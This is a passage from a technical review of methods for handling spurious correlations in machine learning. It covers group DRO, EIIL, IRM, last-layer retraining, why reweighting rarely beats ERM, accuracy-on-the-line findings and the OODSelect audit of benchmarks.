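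Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation with handwritten digits, chest X-rays, faces and online comments. The two halves of the training data differed in a second attribute, such as the patient's sex. A shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time in one half and 80% in the other. In the test data, it agreed only 50% of the time. They trained 306 models, using ERM and four mitigation methods with up to 15 groupings. The table shows results for group DRO and resampling, averaged over the four datasets. Accuracy is for whichever half the model did worse on.

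| Groups used in training | Smallest divergence from the test data | Accuracy on the worse half | Gap between the halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 0.527 | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| Second attribute | 0.527 | 69.4% | 7.2 points |
| Random | 0.527 | 69.3% | 7.5 points |
| Label and shortcut | 0.113 | 77.9% | 3.2 points |
| Label, shortcut and second attribute | 0 | 79.2% | 2.0 points |

Grouping by the second attribute did not close the gap between its own two halves, whereas grouping by label and shortcut halved it.

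The divergence column contains Alloula and colleagues' explanation. They ask how closely the training data can match the test data if one may only change the weights of the groups. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they differ more. If q_j is the share of the test data in category j and p_j is its share of the reweighted training data, the divergence is

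KL = Σ_j q_j ln(q_j / p_j).

(The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but its figures match this formula.)

Here the categories are the eight combinations of label, shortcut and second attribute, each of which makes up 12.5% of the test data. In the training data, two of them make up 23.75% each, two 20%, two 5% and two 1.25%, which gives a divergence of 0.527. Reweighting the two halves can't reduce this. The shortcut is right 95% of the time in one half and 80% in the other, so it is right at least 80% of the time in any mixture. Reweighting groups defined by label and shortcut can bring that figure down to 50%, which leaves a divergence of 0.113 because the second attribute is still unbalanced within those groups.

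The smallest achievable divergence predicted test performance well, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.97. But nearly all the groupings had a divergence of either 0.527 or roughly 0.11, so the correlations mainly confirm that useful groups must depend on both the label and the shortcut.

The divergence also doesn't explain why some groupings do worse than ERM, since reweighting that leaves it unchanged should perform about as well as ERM. Grouping by the second attribute lowered performance in 10 of 16 experiments, in one case by 0.14 on the area under the ROC curve (AUC). Random groups usually lowered it too. Alloula and colleagues suggest that the mitigation methods learn less well than ERM from the same data. If so, using groups that miss the shortcut would lower performance because there would be no benefit to offset the weaker learning.

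### Fixing one shortcut and strengthening another

When the data contain several shortcuts, a method may find only one of them. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset UrbanCars to study this. The task is to tell urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. The background and a nearby object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car in 95% of the training images. The table shows how many points each model fell below its in-distribution accuracy when one or both shortcuts were misleading.

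| Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, both shortcuts labelled | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO, background labelled | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labelled | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for one epoch | 4.2 | 24.7 | 44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for two epochs | 21.5 | 6.8 | 49.6 |

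When group DRO had labels for only one shortcut, it relied less on that shortcut and more on the other. EIIL had the same problem, and training its reference model for one more epoch changed which shortcut it found. After one epoch, the reference model's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61% of the time. After two epochs, both figures were around 71%. JTT changed in the same way between one epoch and two.

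EIIL can therefore do much worse than ERM on data where only one of the shortcuts has changed. With the one-epoch reference model, EIIL was 70.8% accurate on images where only the object was misleading, compared with 86.4% for ERM. But judging by the same results, EIIL would be ahead, by about 77% to 74%, if all four combinations of reliable and misleading shortcuts were equally common.

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains that removing one shortcut can do harm because a shortcut that happens to be right can help outvote one that is wrong. Suppose a core feature is right 80% of the time, the background 90% and the object 85%, and the three are independent given the label. Their log-odds are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.73. Any two outweigh the third, so the most accurate classifier follows the majority. Without the object, the background outweighs the core feature, so the classifier follows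 the background alone.

Whether removing a shortcut helps depends partly on which shortcut changes in the test data. If the background predicts the label correctly only half the time there, removing the object lowers accuracy from 82.5% to 50%. If instead the object is right only half the time, removing it raises accuracy from 85% to 90%.

Worst-group accuracy does not show this harm. In a simplified linear model, Alavi proves that removing more shortcuts never lowers worst-group accuracy but can lower accuracy on other groups. The same pattern appeared in an experiment on bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Removing the background shortcut raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading.

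### When the data don't show which feature is spurious

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that inputs and labels alone can't identify the spurious features without further assumptions. In their example, one feature agrees with the label 75% of the time and another 85%, and their errors are independent. There are two possible explanations:

- The first feature is the core one and is right 75% of the time everywhere. The data combine two equally large sources, in which the second feature is right 80% and 90% of the time.
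- The second feature is the core one and is right 85% of the time everywhere. The first is right 80% of the time in one source and 70% in the other.

Once the sources are pooled, the data are the same in both cases. Any method that uses only the pooled data must therefore produce the same model in each case, and that model can't be right for both.

The first explanation describes Colored MNIST, where the digit's shape is the core feature and its colour is the shortcut. Lin and colleagues built a second version with these roles swapped. In both versions, the shortcut predicted the label correctly for only 10% of the test data.

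| Test accuracy (%) | Colour is the shortcut | Shape is the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| LfF | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM with the true environments | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL treats whatever ERM relies on as spurious. As a result, it scored 53 points higher than ERM in one version and 62 points lower in the other. IRM did well in both because it was given the source of each example. Lin and colleagues therefore suggest using extra information, such as when or where an example was collected, to infer the environments, but this information has to be related to how the shortcut varies.

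Even if a method correctly identifies what is spurious, its groups may not be good enough for IRM and similar methods. Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2022) show in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that such groups must meet two conditions. Every shortcut must be more reliable in some groups than in others, and the labels must occur in the same proportions in every group. EIIL's groups can break both conditions. If there are two independent shortcuts, EIIL may split the data by the stronger one and leave the weaker one equally reliable in both groups, so IRM does not penalise the model for using it. EIIL's groups on MultiNLI also had different label proportions, with one label 2.87 times as common as another in one group and 0.17 times as common in the other group.

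Chen and colleagues' own method, SCILL, starts with a weak model of the shortcut. It sorts examples by that model's predictions and keeps splitting them until the predictions no longer help predict the label within a group. It then reweights the examples to equalise the label proportions. With IRM as the training method, SCILL scored 69.1% on HANS, compared with 65.4% for EIIL and 64.9% for ERM. Without the reweighting, SCILL scored 64.3%, and reweighting EIIL's groups instead gave 63.9%, so the gain seems to require both SCILL's groups and the reweighting. The gain over ERM is only moderately larger than the standard deviation across ERM's runs, which was 3 points. The weak model also used handmade features, so SCILL did not have to discover the shortcut itself.

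### Choosing models with the same groups

Some methods use their guessed groups both to train models and to choose among them. If the groups don't capture a shortcut during training, they don't capture it during selection either, so a model that relies on it can look equally good in every group.

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of selecting models on guessed groups, using images of digits with two shortcuts, colour and a small patch. EIIL's accuracy was 63.6% when they selected its models using test data, but 51.0% when they used EIIL's own groups, about the same as ERM's 50.6%. SCILL scored 67.5% with either selection method, so guessed groups can work for selection if they are good enough.

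Tuning should prevent a method from doing worse than ERM, but only if the validation score measures the performance we care about. Liu and colleagues point out that JTT becomes ERM if it doesn't repeat any misclassified training examples, so with a large enough validation set it should do at least as well. When Alloula and colleagues chose JTT's models by overall validation accuracy, its AUC on the unbiased test data was 0.734 for chest X-rays and 0.786 for online comments, below ERM's 0.740 and 0.805. When they chose the models using groups defined by label and shortcut, JTT beat ERM on both, with 0.791 and 0.831.

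Joshi and colleagues found that a poor choice of hyperparameters could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 70%, even within carefully chosen ranges. This risk does not show up in comparisons that use true group labels to select every method's checkpoint, as *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) does.

### Better guesses and a few group labels

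Group labels can contain many errors and still help. Alloula and colleagues defined groups by class label and shortcut, then corrupted up to half of the group labels. Accuracy on the worse half of the data fell from 77.9% to 74.1%, still above ERM's 70.5%. Random errors leave much of the relevant information in place, whereas groups based on the wrong feature contain none of it.

Better methods of inferring groups can do nearly as well as using the true groups. The detector in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* flags examples whose predictions change when the input changes slightly. In the single Waterbirds run mentioned earlier, it achieved about four fifths of the improvement in worst-group accuracy that true groups gave. On Joshi and colleagues' dataset with a slowly learned shortcut, JTT fell well short of balancing the true groups, but EIIL was 4 points behind. SSA, which uses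 a validation set with group labels to infer the training groups, was about one point behind. All three methods used group labels for tuning.

A small labelled set can be enough. The method in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reached 89.8% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with about 60 reference examples, roughly 1% of the training and validation data. It reached 89.3% without group labels, but needed a validation set that resembled the test data, which also provides information about the shift.

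Errors in these few labels do more harm than errors in the rest. When 30% of the reference examples had the wrong class label, worst-group accuracy fell from 90.9% to 82.5%. In *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025), by contrast, worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when up to 40% of the other training labels were wrong, as long as the small group-labelled set was clean.

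Another option is to train on edited images instead of using group labels. Each edit changes a suspected shortcut, such as the background, but not the correct label. Alavi's method uses the model's mistakes to propose these edits. With ready-made edits for the known shortcuts, worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 94.1%, compared with 86.9% for DFR, which used group labels. With generated edits, accuracy fell to 72.0%, far above ERM's 20.0%. On CelebA, generated edits gave 42.8%, slightly below ERM's 44.8%. Alavi attributes the weaker results mainly to the image editor, since only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the type of background as intended.

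## Why is ERM so hard to beat?

Methods that receive the right groups, or a good description of the shortcut, also gain little on most new datasets, so wrong groups can't be the whole explanation. Models that are more accurate in distribution are usually more accurate elsewhere too, so a method that gives up in-distribution accuracy tends to lose accuracy elsewhere. Features that look spurious often still help on new data. ERM already learns most of the core features, so other methods have less to add. Once a network fits all its training examples, reweighting them changes little. Each of these explanations has exceptions.

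### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, mostly for classifying images, ranging from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks. They tested each model on held-out data from its training source and on data from elsewhere. They then rescaled both accuracies with the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and plotted one against the other. For most pairs of datasets, the models lay close to a single line.

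The table shows how well the line fits. R² is the share of the variation in rescaled OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Training data | New data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CIFAR-10.2, a test set rebuilt in the same way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, the same classes from another source | 0.991 | 949 |
| Satellite images | Later years, least accurate region | 0.984 | 162 |
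| Wildlife photographs, pretrained models | New cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife photographs, models without pretraining | New cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

Changing the hyperparameters, stopping training earlier or adding more data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. A mitigation method that loses in-distribution accuracy therefore starts at a disadvantage. Suppose that the line has a slope of 1 on the probit scale, and that ERM is 95% accurate in distribution and 85% accurate on new data. A model on the same line with 93% accuracy in distribution would score only 80.7% on new data, so a method that lost those two points would have to score 4.3 points above the line to match ERM. Mitigation methods are likely to lose some in-distribution accuracy. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for models trained by ERM, a trade-off between avoiding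 a spurious feature and keeping the in-distribution test loss low.

But the line only describes a correlation among existing models, and Miller and colleagues leave open whether a robustness method could rise above it. All their datasets contain images, so the results may not carry over to NLI or sentiment analysis. They also found exceptions. On Camelyon17, the tissue-slide dataset, models with 95% accuracy in distribution scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on slides from a new hospital.

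Shortcuts can also break the pattern. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong labels combined with irrelevant features can make the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy negative. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a case where the link between an example's source and its label changes at test time. As ERM training continued, worst-group accuracy on the shifted data rose slowly or even fell, so ERM still did poorly when the best checkpoint was chosen on that data. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, found no strong positive correlation between the two accuracies on benchmarks where a spurious correlation reverses. The line may therefore be an artefact of the usual tests, a possibility covered in the next section.

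### Causal features against all features

One popular idea is to use only features that cause the outcome, because a causal mechanism should stay the same in a new domain. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 tabular tasks, such as predicting income, unemployment or diabetes. They sorted the features by consulting published research and a medical practitioner. For diabetes, they counted education and former smoking as causal, and high blood pressure as anti-causal because diabetes contributes to it. They classed obesity as "arguably causal" because it raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin treatment can also increase weight.

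Models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, both in and out of domain on all 16 tasks. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features always improved out-of-domain accuracy. IRM and four related methods, tested on eight tasks, never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Surprisingly, the only feature whose removal clearly helped was a causal one, the skill that a school exercise tests.

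This result is partly due to how few features counted as causal. The hospital mortality task had only 5 causal features out of 7,491, and on seven of the 16 tasks the causal models often did little more than predict the most common label. Later results in *When Shifts Happen*, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, use the same three sets of features and separate the effects better. The table shows their OOD accuracy.

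| Method | Causal features | Causal and arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network, ERM | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Neural network, group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| Neural network, IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from the arguably causal features. The remaining features change the score by at most two points and sometimes lower it. With all the features, group DRO scored one point lower than ERM, and IRM scored 8.4 points lower than ERM.

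Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that many of the features Nastl and Hardt classified as causal were among those whose relation to the outcome changed most between domains, while for many non-causal features it hardly changed. The experiment therefore shows that the assumptions behind causal prediction fail on these datasets, not that the theory is wrong, and Nastl and Hardt say much the same.

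To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues simulated an outcome

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r is a set of non-causal features and s is 1 in training. When s was also 1 in testing, the model with all the features predicted better. When s was −1, the causal model did. The point where they tie is easy to calculate if r averages zero and is independent of x. With V for the variance of b·r, the squared error (apart from the noise) is (1 − s)²V with all the features and s²V with only the causal one. Using all the features is therefore better whenever s is above ½, so the non-causal relation can lose almost half its strength before it does harm.

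Unmeasured variables can make the causal features unstable too. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, give the example of predicting who receives food stamps in different US states, each with its own eligibility rules. If a hidden variable affects both the features and the outcome, and its distribution changes between environments, there may be no fixed relation between the observed features and the outcome. An extra feature can then help by acting as a proxy for the hidden variable, even if it has no causal effect itself.

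### Words that are necessary but not sufficient

Language has a further complication, since many of its supposed shortcuts are part of the meaning. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate two properties of a feature:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if one changed the feature, among examples that have both the feature and the label.
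- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither.

In film reviews, "Spielberg" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, so a model can safely ignore it, but it can't safely ignore "not". If a premise says that a difference compounds to a large sum over time, "The difference will not grow" contradicts it, but "The difference will grow" doesn't. "Not" is necessary for the contradiction here, although it is far from sufficient for one in general. Word overlap is similar, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually destroys an entailment.

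Joshi and colleagues repeatedly removed from RoBERTa's representations whatever a linear classifier could use to detect word overlap. Accuracy then fell sharply on non-entailments with high overlap, the examples that mitigation methods are supposed to help. Removing an artificial shortcut, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, had little effect.

Balancing the data is less drastic, but it doesn't teach the model what the rarer examples require. When Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa only on high-overlap examples with balanced labels, it did badly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments. A model needs world knowledge to infer that someone who lives in northern Canada lives in a cold place, and high-overlap entailments seldom require such knowledge.

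ERM may also leave fewer errors to correct than HANS suggests. BERT labelled only 12.9% of the non-entailments in HANS correctly, but 82.5% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MultiNLI's own evaluation data. For the large version of RoBERTa, the figures were 56.2% and 93.6%. HANS requires grammar that is rare in MultiNLI, such as the passive voice, so a low score doesn't only reflect reliance on overlap. On MultiNLI's high-overlap non-entailments, even a perfect method could improve RoBERTa by only 6.4 points.

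### Good features, badly weighted

Most of group DRO's advantage over ERM in worst-group accuracy disappears once DFR retrains the last layer of both models. On MultiNLI, Izmailov and colleagues measured 67% for ERM and 74% for group DRO before retraining, and 73% for both afterwards. On CivilComments, retraining raised ERM from 61% to 79%, about the same as the 80% that group DRO reached without retraining. Across six datasets, no group method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining.

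Differences between networks mattered more than differences between training objectives. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a last layer to an ImageNet-pretrained network that had never been trained on Waterbirds, and its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%. When they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds, accuracy rose only to 92.9%. With a larger and more extensively pretrained network, ERM followed by DFR reached 97.2%.

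In the same experiments, DFR partly restored accuracy on the line. Many of the 78 networks trained on Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, and worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy. After DFR, networks with higher average accuracy also had higher worst-group accuracy. In-distribution accuracy was therefore a good guide to the quality of the core features, even when the original last layer used them poorly. The chest X-rays were an exception, and DFR often improved results on them only slightly.

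These results suggest that a method can help most by correcting the last layer, which needs only a small balanced dataset, or by starting from a better network. They may also explain why large gains in worst-group accuracy often come with small gains on new sources, since a new last layer can't supply features that the network never learned. If the network has the right features, training a new last layer on some labelled data from the new source may be enough. Kirichenko and colleagues cite earlier work in which ERM features gave strong results this way.

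However, ERM does not always learn the core features well. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), it does so only if the core features are much less noisy than the spurious ones, meaning that they leave much less of the label unexplained. A bird's shape meets this condition, but the core feature in the first section's worked example does not, because it is noisier than the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023), Le, Schlötterer and Seifert applied DFR to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but remained susceptible to spurious correlations.

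### Reweighting a model that fits its training data

The effect of group weights can fade during training, so adding them to ordinary training may not correct the last layer. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images a network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, the effect had disappeared for most weights. The same happened when they fine-tuned BERT to recognise paraphrases.

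A linear model with three weights shows why. The weights are for a core feature, a shortcut and a quirk that occurs in only one training example, such as a rare name. The model should output 1 for every example below. (Examples with the opposite label could be mirror images of these, which would change nothing.)

- Nine identical aligned examples have the features (1, 2, 0).
- One conflicting example has the features (1, −2, 4).

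Training starts with all three weights at zero and reduces the squared error by gradient descent. Every step adds a multiple of (1, 2, 0) and a multiple of (1, −2, 4) to the weights. Reweighting the examples changes the size of these multiples but not the two directions, and only one combination of them fits all the data:

¼ · (1, 2, 0) + 1/12 · (1, −2, 4) = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

ERM and reweighting both end at these weights if training continues until the error is zero. A new conflicting example without the quirk, (1, −2, 0), then scores −⅓, so the model gets it wrong. The weights (1, 0, 0), which use only the core feature, would also fit the training data perfectly, but neither method can reach them starting from zero weights.

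The two methods do differ during training. After one step, ERM's weights are proportional to (10, 16, 4), which gives the new example a negative score. If the two groups count equally, the weights are proportional to (2, 0, 4), and the score is positive. Stopping early can therefore preserve the advantage of counting the groups equally, which further training would remove.

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result. It covers example weights that change during training, as in group DRO, as long as they settle at values above zero. With squared error, it holds for linear models with more parameters than training examples and, approximately, for very wide neural networks.

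Classifiers usually minimise the logistic loss, which never reaches zero, so the weights of a linear model grow without limit. Their direction still converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. That boundary depends on where the examples lie, not on how heavily the loss weights each one. In the example above, the max-margin classifier again gives the three features equal weight. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) also analyse this effect formally in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

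A product of experts probably has the same weakness. It adds a fixed amount to each label's score, and Zhai and colleagues note that such additions affect the course of training but not the final direction.

A penalty on large weights can preserve the effect of reweighting, but Zhai and colleagues prove that it must be strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse. This agrees with the group DRO experiments described earlier, which required either a strong penalty or early stopping. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, penalising large weights restored some of the effect of reweighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not.

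The theory assumes very long training, and its results for neural networks apply only to networks so wide that they behave almost like linear models. People usually fine-tune BERT for only a few epochs, and group DRO's gain on MultiNLI came from stopping early. The theory therefore explains why reweighting fails after long training, but not why methods with early stopping also gain little in new domains. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this, citing DomainBed and WILDS.

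Discarding examples can work where reweighting fails. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain this by arguing that large models tend to memorise as few examples as possible. In the first section's worked example, a model that follows the shortcut has to memorise 5 of every 100 training examples, and one that follows the core feature has to memorise 20. Reweighting doesn't change these counts. But if we keep all 5 conflicting examples and only 5 aligned ones, a model that follows the shortcut has to memorise 5 of the 10, and one that follows the core feature only 2 on average. The drawback is that the training set shrinks to a tenth of its size.

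Zhai and colleagues suggest using more training data, data augmentation or a better pretrained starting point, since these change the final solution even when reweighting the training examples does not. In a large comparison by Wiles and colleagues, most of the gains also came from augmentation and pretraining.

### Why ERM learns shortcuts at all

ERM can still rely on shortcuts. In the worked example, it follows the shortcut because the core feature is often wrong. Nagarajan and colleagues ask why it also uses shortcuts when the core feature is always right. To rule out simpler explanations, they study tasks that ought to be easy. The core feature determines the label and has the same distribution everywhere. The shortcut has only two values in training and is independent of the core feature given the label. The model receives the core feature and the shortcut as separate inputs.

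In the simplest such task, the core feature and the shortcut each have only two values, and the max-margin classifier ignores the shortcut. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two properties of larger datasets that make a classifier use it.

One reason ERM uses the shortcut is geometric skew, which means that a model needs larger weights to fit many varied examples with the core feature than to fit a few. A solution with smaller weights uses the shortcut for the majority and memorises the conflicting examples, as the three-weight model above does. Its solution (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) has a length of 0.58, compared with 1 for the core-only weights, and gradient descent from zero finds the shortest solution that fits. The same bias towards small weights therefore leads ERM to the shortcut and makes reweighting ineffective.

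Statistical skew, by contrast, comes from stopping training before the model reaches its final solution. Suppose that both features are +1 or −1, the core feature always matches the label, and the shortcut matches it 95% of the time. With the exponential loss, which is similar to the logistic loss, the shortcut's weight rises towards ½ ln 19, or about 1.47. The core feature's weight grows without limit, but only logarithmically with training time, so doubling the time eventually adds about 0.7. The model's relative reliance on the shortcut therefore fades very slowly. Reweighting does help here, because the shortcut's weight stays at zero when the groups are weighted equally.

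Nagarajan and colleagues prove that, in these easy tasks, linear classifiers don't rely on the shortcut if neither skew is present. They also added a shortcut to images of handwritten digits and reversed it in testing. The more reliable the shortcut was in training, the lower the test accuracy of a max-margin classifier, even though the digits alone could perfectly separate the training examples. They think the DomainBed results suggest that researchers may not yet have found a method that substantially improves on ERM, and that these results don't excuse its failures.

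## Do the usual tests contain the shifts these methods were built for?

Most of the usual tests probably don't contain these shifts. On most popular benchmarks, the models that do best on the training distribution also do best in the new domain. This suggests that the shortcuts still help there, so a method that removes them has little to gain. When researchers deliberately reverse a shortcut, IRM beats ERM by wide margins. The methods' weak record on the usual tests therefore matters less if real shifts often make shortcuts misleading.

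### When a shift penalises a shortcut

In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that ERM looks strong because of the choice of datasets. They call a benchmark misspecified if researchers use it to test robustness to spurious correlations but its shift doesn't make those correlations harmful. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo put the conditions more simply in their earlier paper: the shortcut must either reverse outside the training distribution or become weak enough relative to the noise.

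The worked example from the first section shows how weak the shortcut must be in the test data before relying on it lowers accuracy there. Suppose several models differ only in how often they follow the shortcut when the two cues disagree, and call this fraction a. Their in-distribution accuracy is 0.80 + 0.15a. If the shortcut is right with probability p in the test data, their accuracy there is 0.80 + (p − 0.80)a. At p = 0.9, both accuracies rise with a, so the models that rely most on the shortcut are the most accurate on both tests. Test accuracy falls as in-distribution accuracy rises only when p is below 0.8, the same break-even point as before.

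Whether a test contains the shifts these methods were built for also depends on the training data. In the Colored MNIST experiments in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022), adding another domain with the usual relation between colour and label left accuracy in the worst domain far below the median, while adding one with reversed colours brought the two much closer.

DomainBed's version of Colored MNIST has this problem because each domain takes a turn as the test domain. When the test domain is the one where colour matches the label 90% of the time, colour matches the label 80% and 10% of the time in the two training domains, or 45% on average. ERM then gains little from using colour. Only one of the three turns tests the kind of shift that IRM was built for, and it counts for only a third of the average score.

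### Which benchmarks pass?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues audited leading datasets and found that most still showed accuracy on the line and so failed. Based on the few that passed, they recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change the data abruptly. Colored MNIST passes by design when the test set has the reversed colours. Machlanski and colleagues raised a similar objection to Nastl and Hardt's tabular tasks.

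Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and correlated their accuracy in and out of distribution. They count a correlation above 0.3 as accuracy on the line. PACS, VLCS, Terra Incognita (wildlife photographs), Camelyon17, CivilComments and a collection of chest X-rays all exceed this threshold, most with correlations of 0.8 or more, so by this standard they fail as tests of methods that avoid spurious correlations.

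The answer can depend on which models and which parts of the data researchers include. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets* (Teney, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found inverse correlations on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets, although an earlier large study had found none. CivilComments is also unclear. Its correlation over the whole test set is 0.98, but *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (Stanford HAI, 2025), an account of the audit, reports that spurious correlations were a concern there too.

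A positive correlation doesn't prove that a shortcut is harmless, because weak models tend to do badly everywhere. In the worked example with p = 0.7, a model that follows the shortcut scores 95% in distribution and 70% on the new data, while a core-only model scores 80% on both. Suppose there are also two badly trained versions that guess at random on half the inputs. The shortcut version scores 72.5% in distribution and 60% on the new data, and the core-only version scores 65% on both. Across these four models, the correlation between the two scores is +0.43, even though the well-trained shortcut model scores 10 points lower on the new data than the well-trained core-only model. A negative correlation doesn't prove that there is a shortcut either, since Sanyal and colleagues showed that noisy labels and irrelevant features can also produce one.

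### Looking for hidden failures with OODSelect

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues suspected that a positive correlation over a whole test set could hide examples on which better models do worse. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such examples:

1. Train many different models on the same training domains and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which examples in the new domain each model classifies correctly.
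3. Fix a subset size S and give each example j a selection weight s_j between 0 and 1. Use gradient descent to minimise corr(A, B_s) + λ(S − Σ_j s_j)², where A holds the models' in-distribution accuracies, B_s holds their accuracies on the selected examples, and λ controls how strictly the search keeps to size S.
4. Measure the correlation again on models that played no part in the selection.

The table shows the largest subset on each dataset for which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. The rank correlation uses only the order of the models, so a few unusual models affect it less.

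| Test data | Correlation, all examples | Largest inverse subset | Correlation on subset | Rank correlation on subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another source | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | above 0.3 | 30% | −0.3 or lower | – |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
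| Terra Incognita | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 6% | −0.3 or lower | – |

The subset is more than half of the test data only for the chest X-rays. For hospital 5, the rank correlation is positive, so a few models probably account for the negative figure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that using rank correlations doesn't change their conclusions, which is true for most of these datasets but not for hospital 5.

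### Could the selection produce the pattern by itself?

Selecting the examples could produce some of this pattern by itself. Even if models made their mistakes completely at random, one could find examples that the better models happened to get wrong. But that pattern would vanish on new models, and the reported correlations come from models that weren't used to select the examples. On the chest X-rays, the pattern also held, though more weakly, when the models used for selection and for testing came from different families of networks. Subsets chosen separately at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance. The selected examples therefore have something in common that affects many models in the same way.

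It is less clear that this is a shortcut. The researchers held out models but not examples, so they showed that better models do worse on examples chosen for that very pattern. Mislabelled examples could fit the pattern, because a better model is more likely to predict the true label, which counts as an error, while a weak model sometimes matches the wrong label by accident.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues compared OODSelect with three simpler ways of choosing examples. Random subsets mostly gave strong positive correlations, as the full data did. The images least like the training images, as measured by the image model CLIP, often gave positive correlations too. The examples that most models got wrong gave correlations near zero. The researchers take this as evidence that OODSelect isn't just finding difficult or mislabelled examples.

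That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because when almost every model fails on an example, little variation is left to correlate with anything. The hardest examples would also leave out any mislabelled example that weak models sometimes get "right". And the correlation on the hardest examples wasn't always near zero. At some subset sizes it fell to −0.44 on the chest X-rays and −0.51 on hospital 5.

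Better evidence against wrong labels comes from vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on these tasks. If most of the selected examples were mislabelled, the more accurate of these models should also have done worse on them. Instead they did better, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00. This fits the idea that the other models learned something harmful from the training domains. (It doesn't show that vision-language models avoid shortcuts, as the researchers point out, because both sets of images may be equally new or equally familiar to them.)

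Better models may also do worse on only a small part of an inverse subset. Suppose they do worse on 5,000 examples, and every model gets another 50,000 right. Pooling the two sets shrinks the differences in accuracy between models, but leaves the correlation between pooled and in-distribution accuracy almost unchanged. Much of an inverse subset containing 77% of the X-rays could therefore consist of images on which the models hardly differ.

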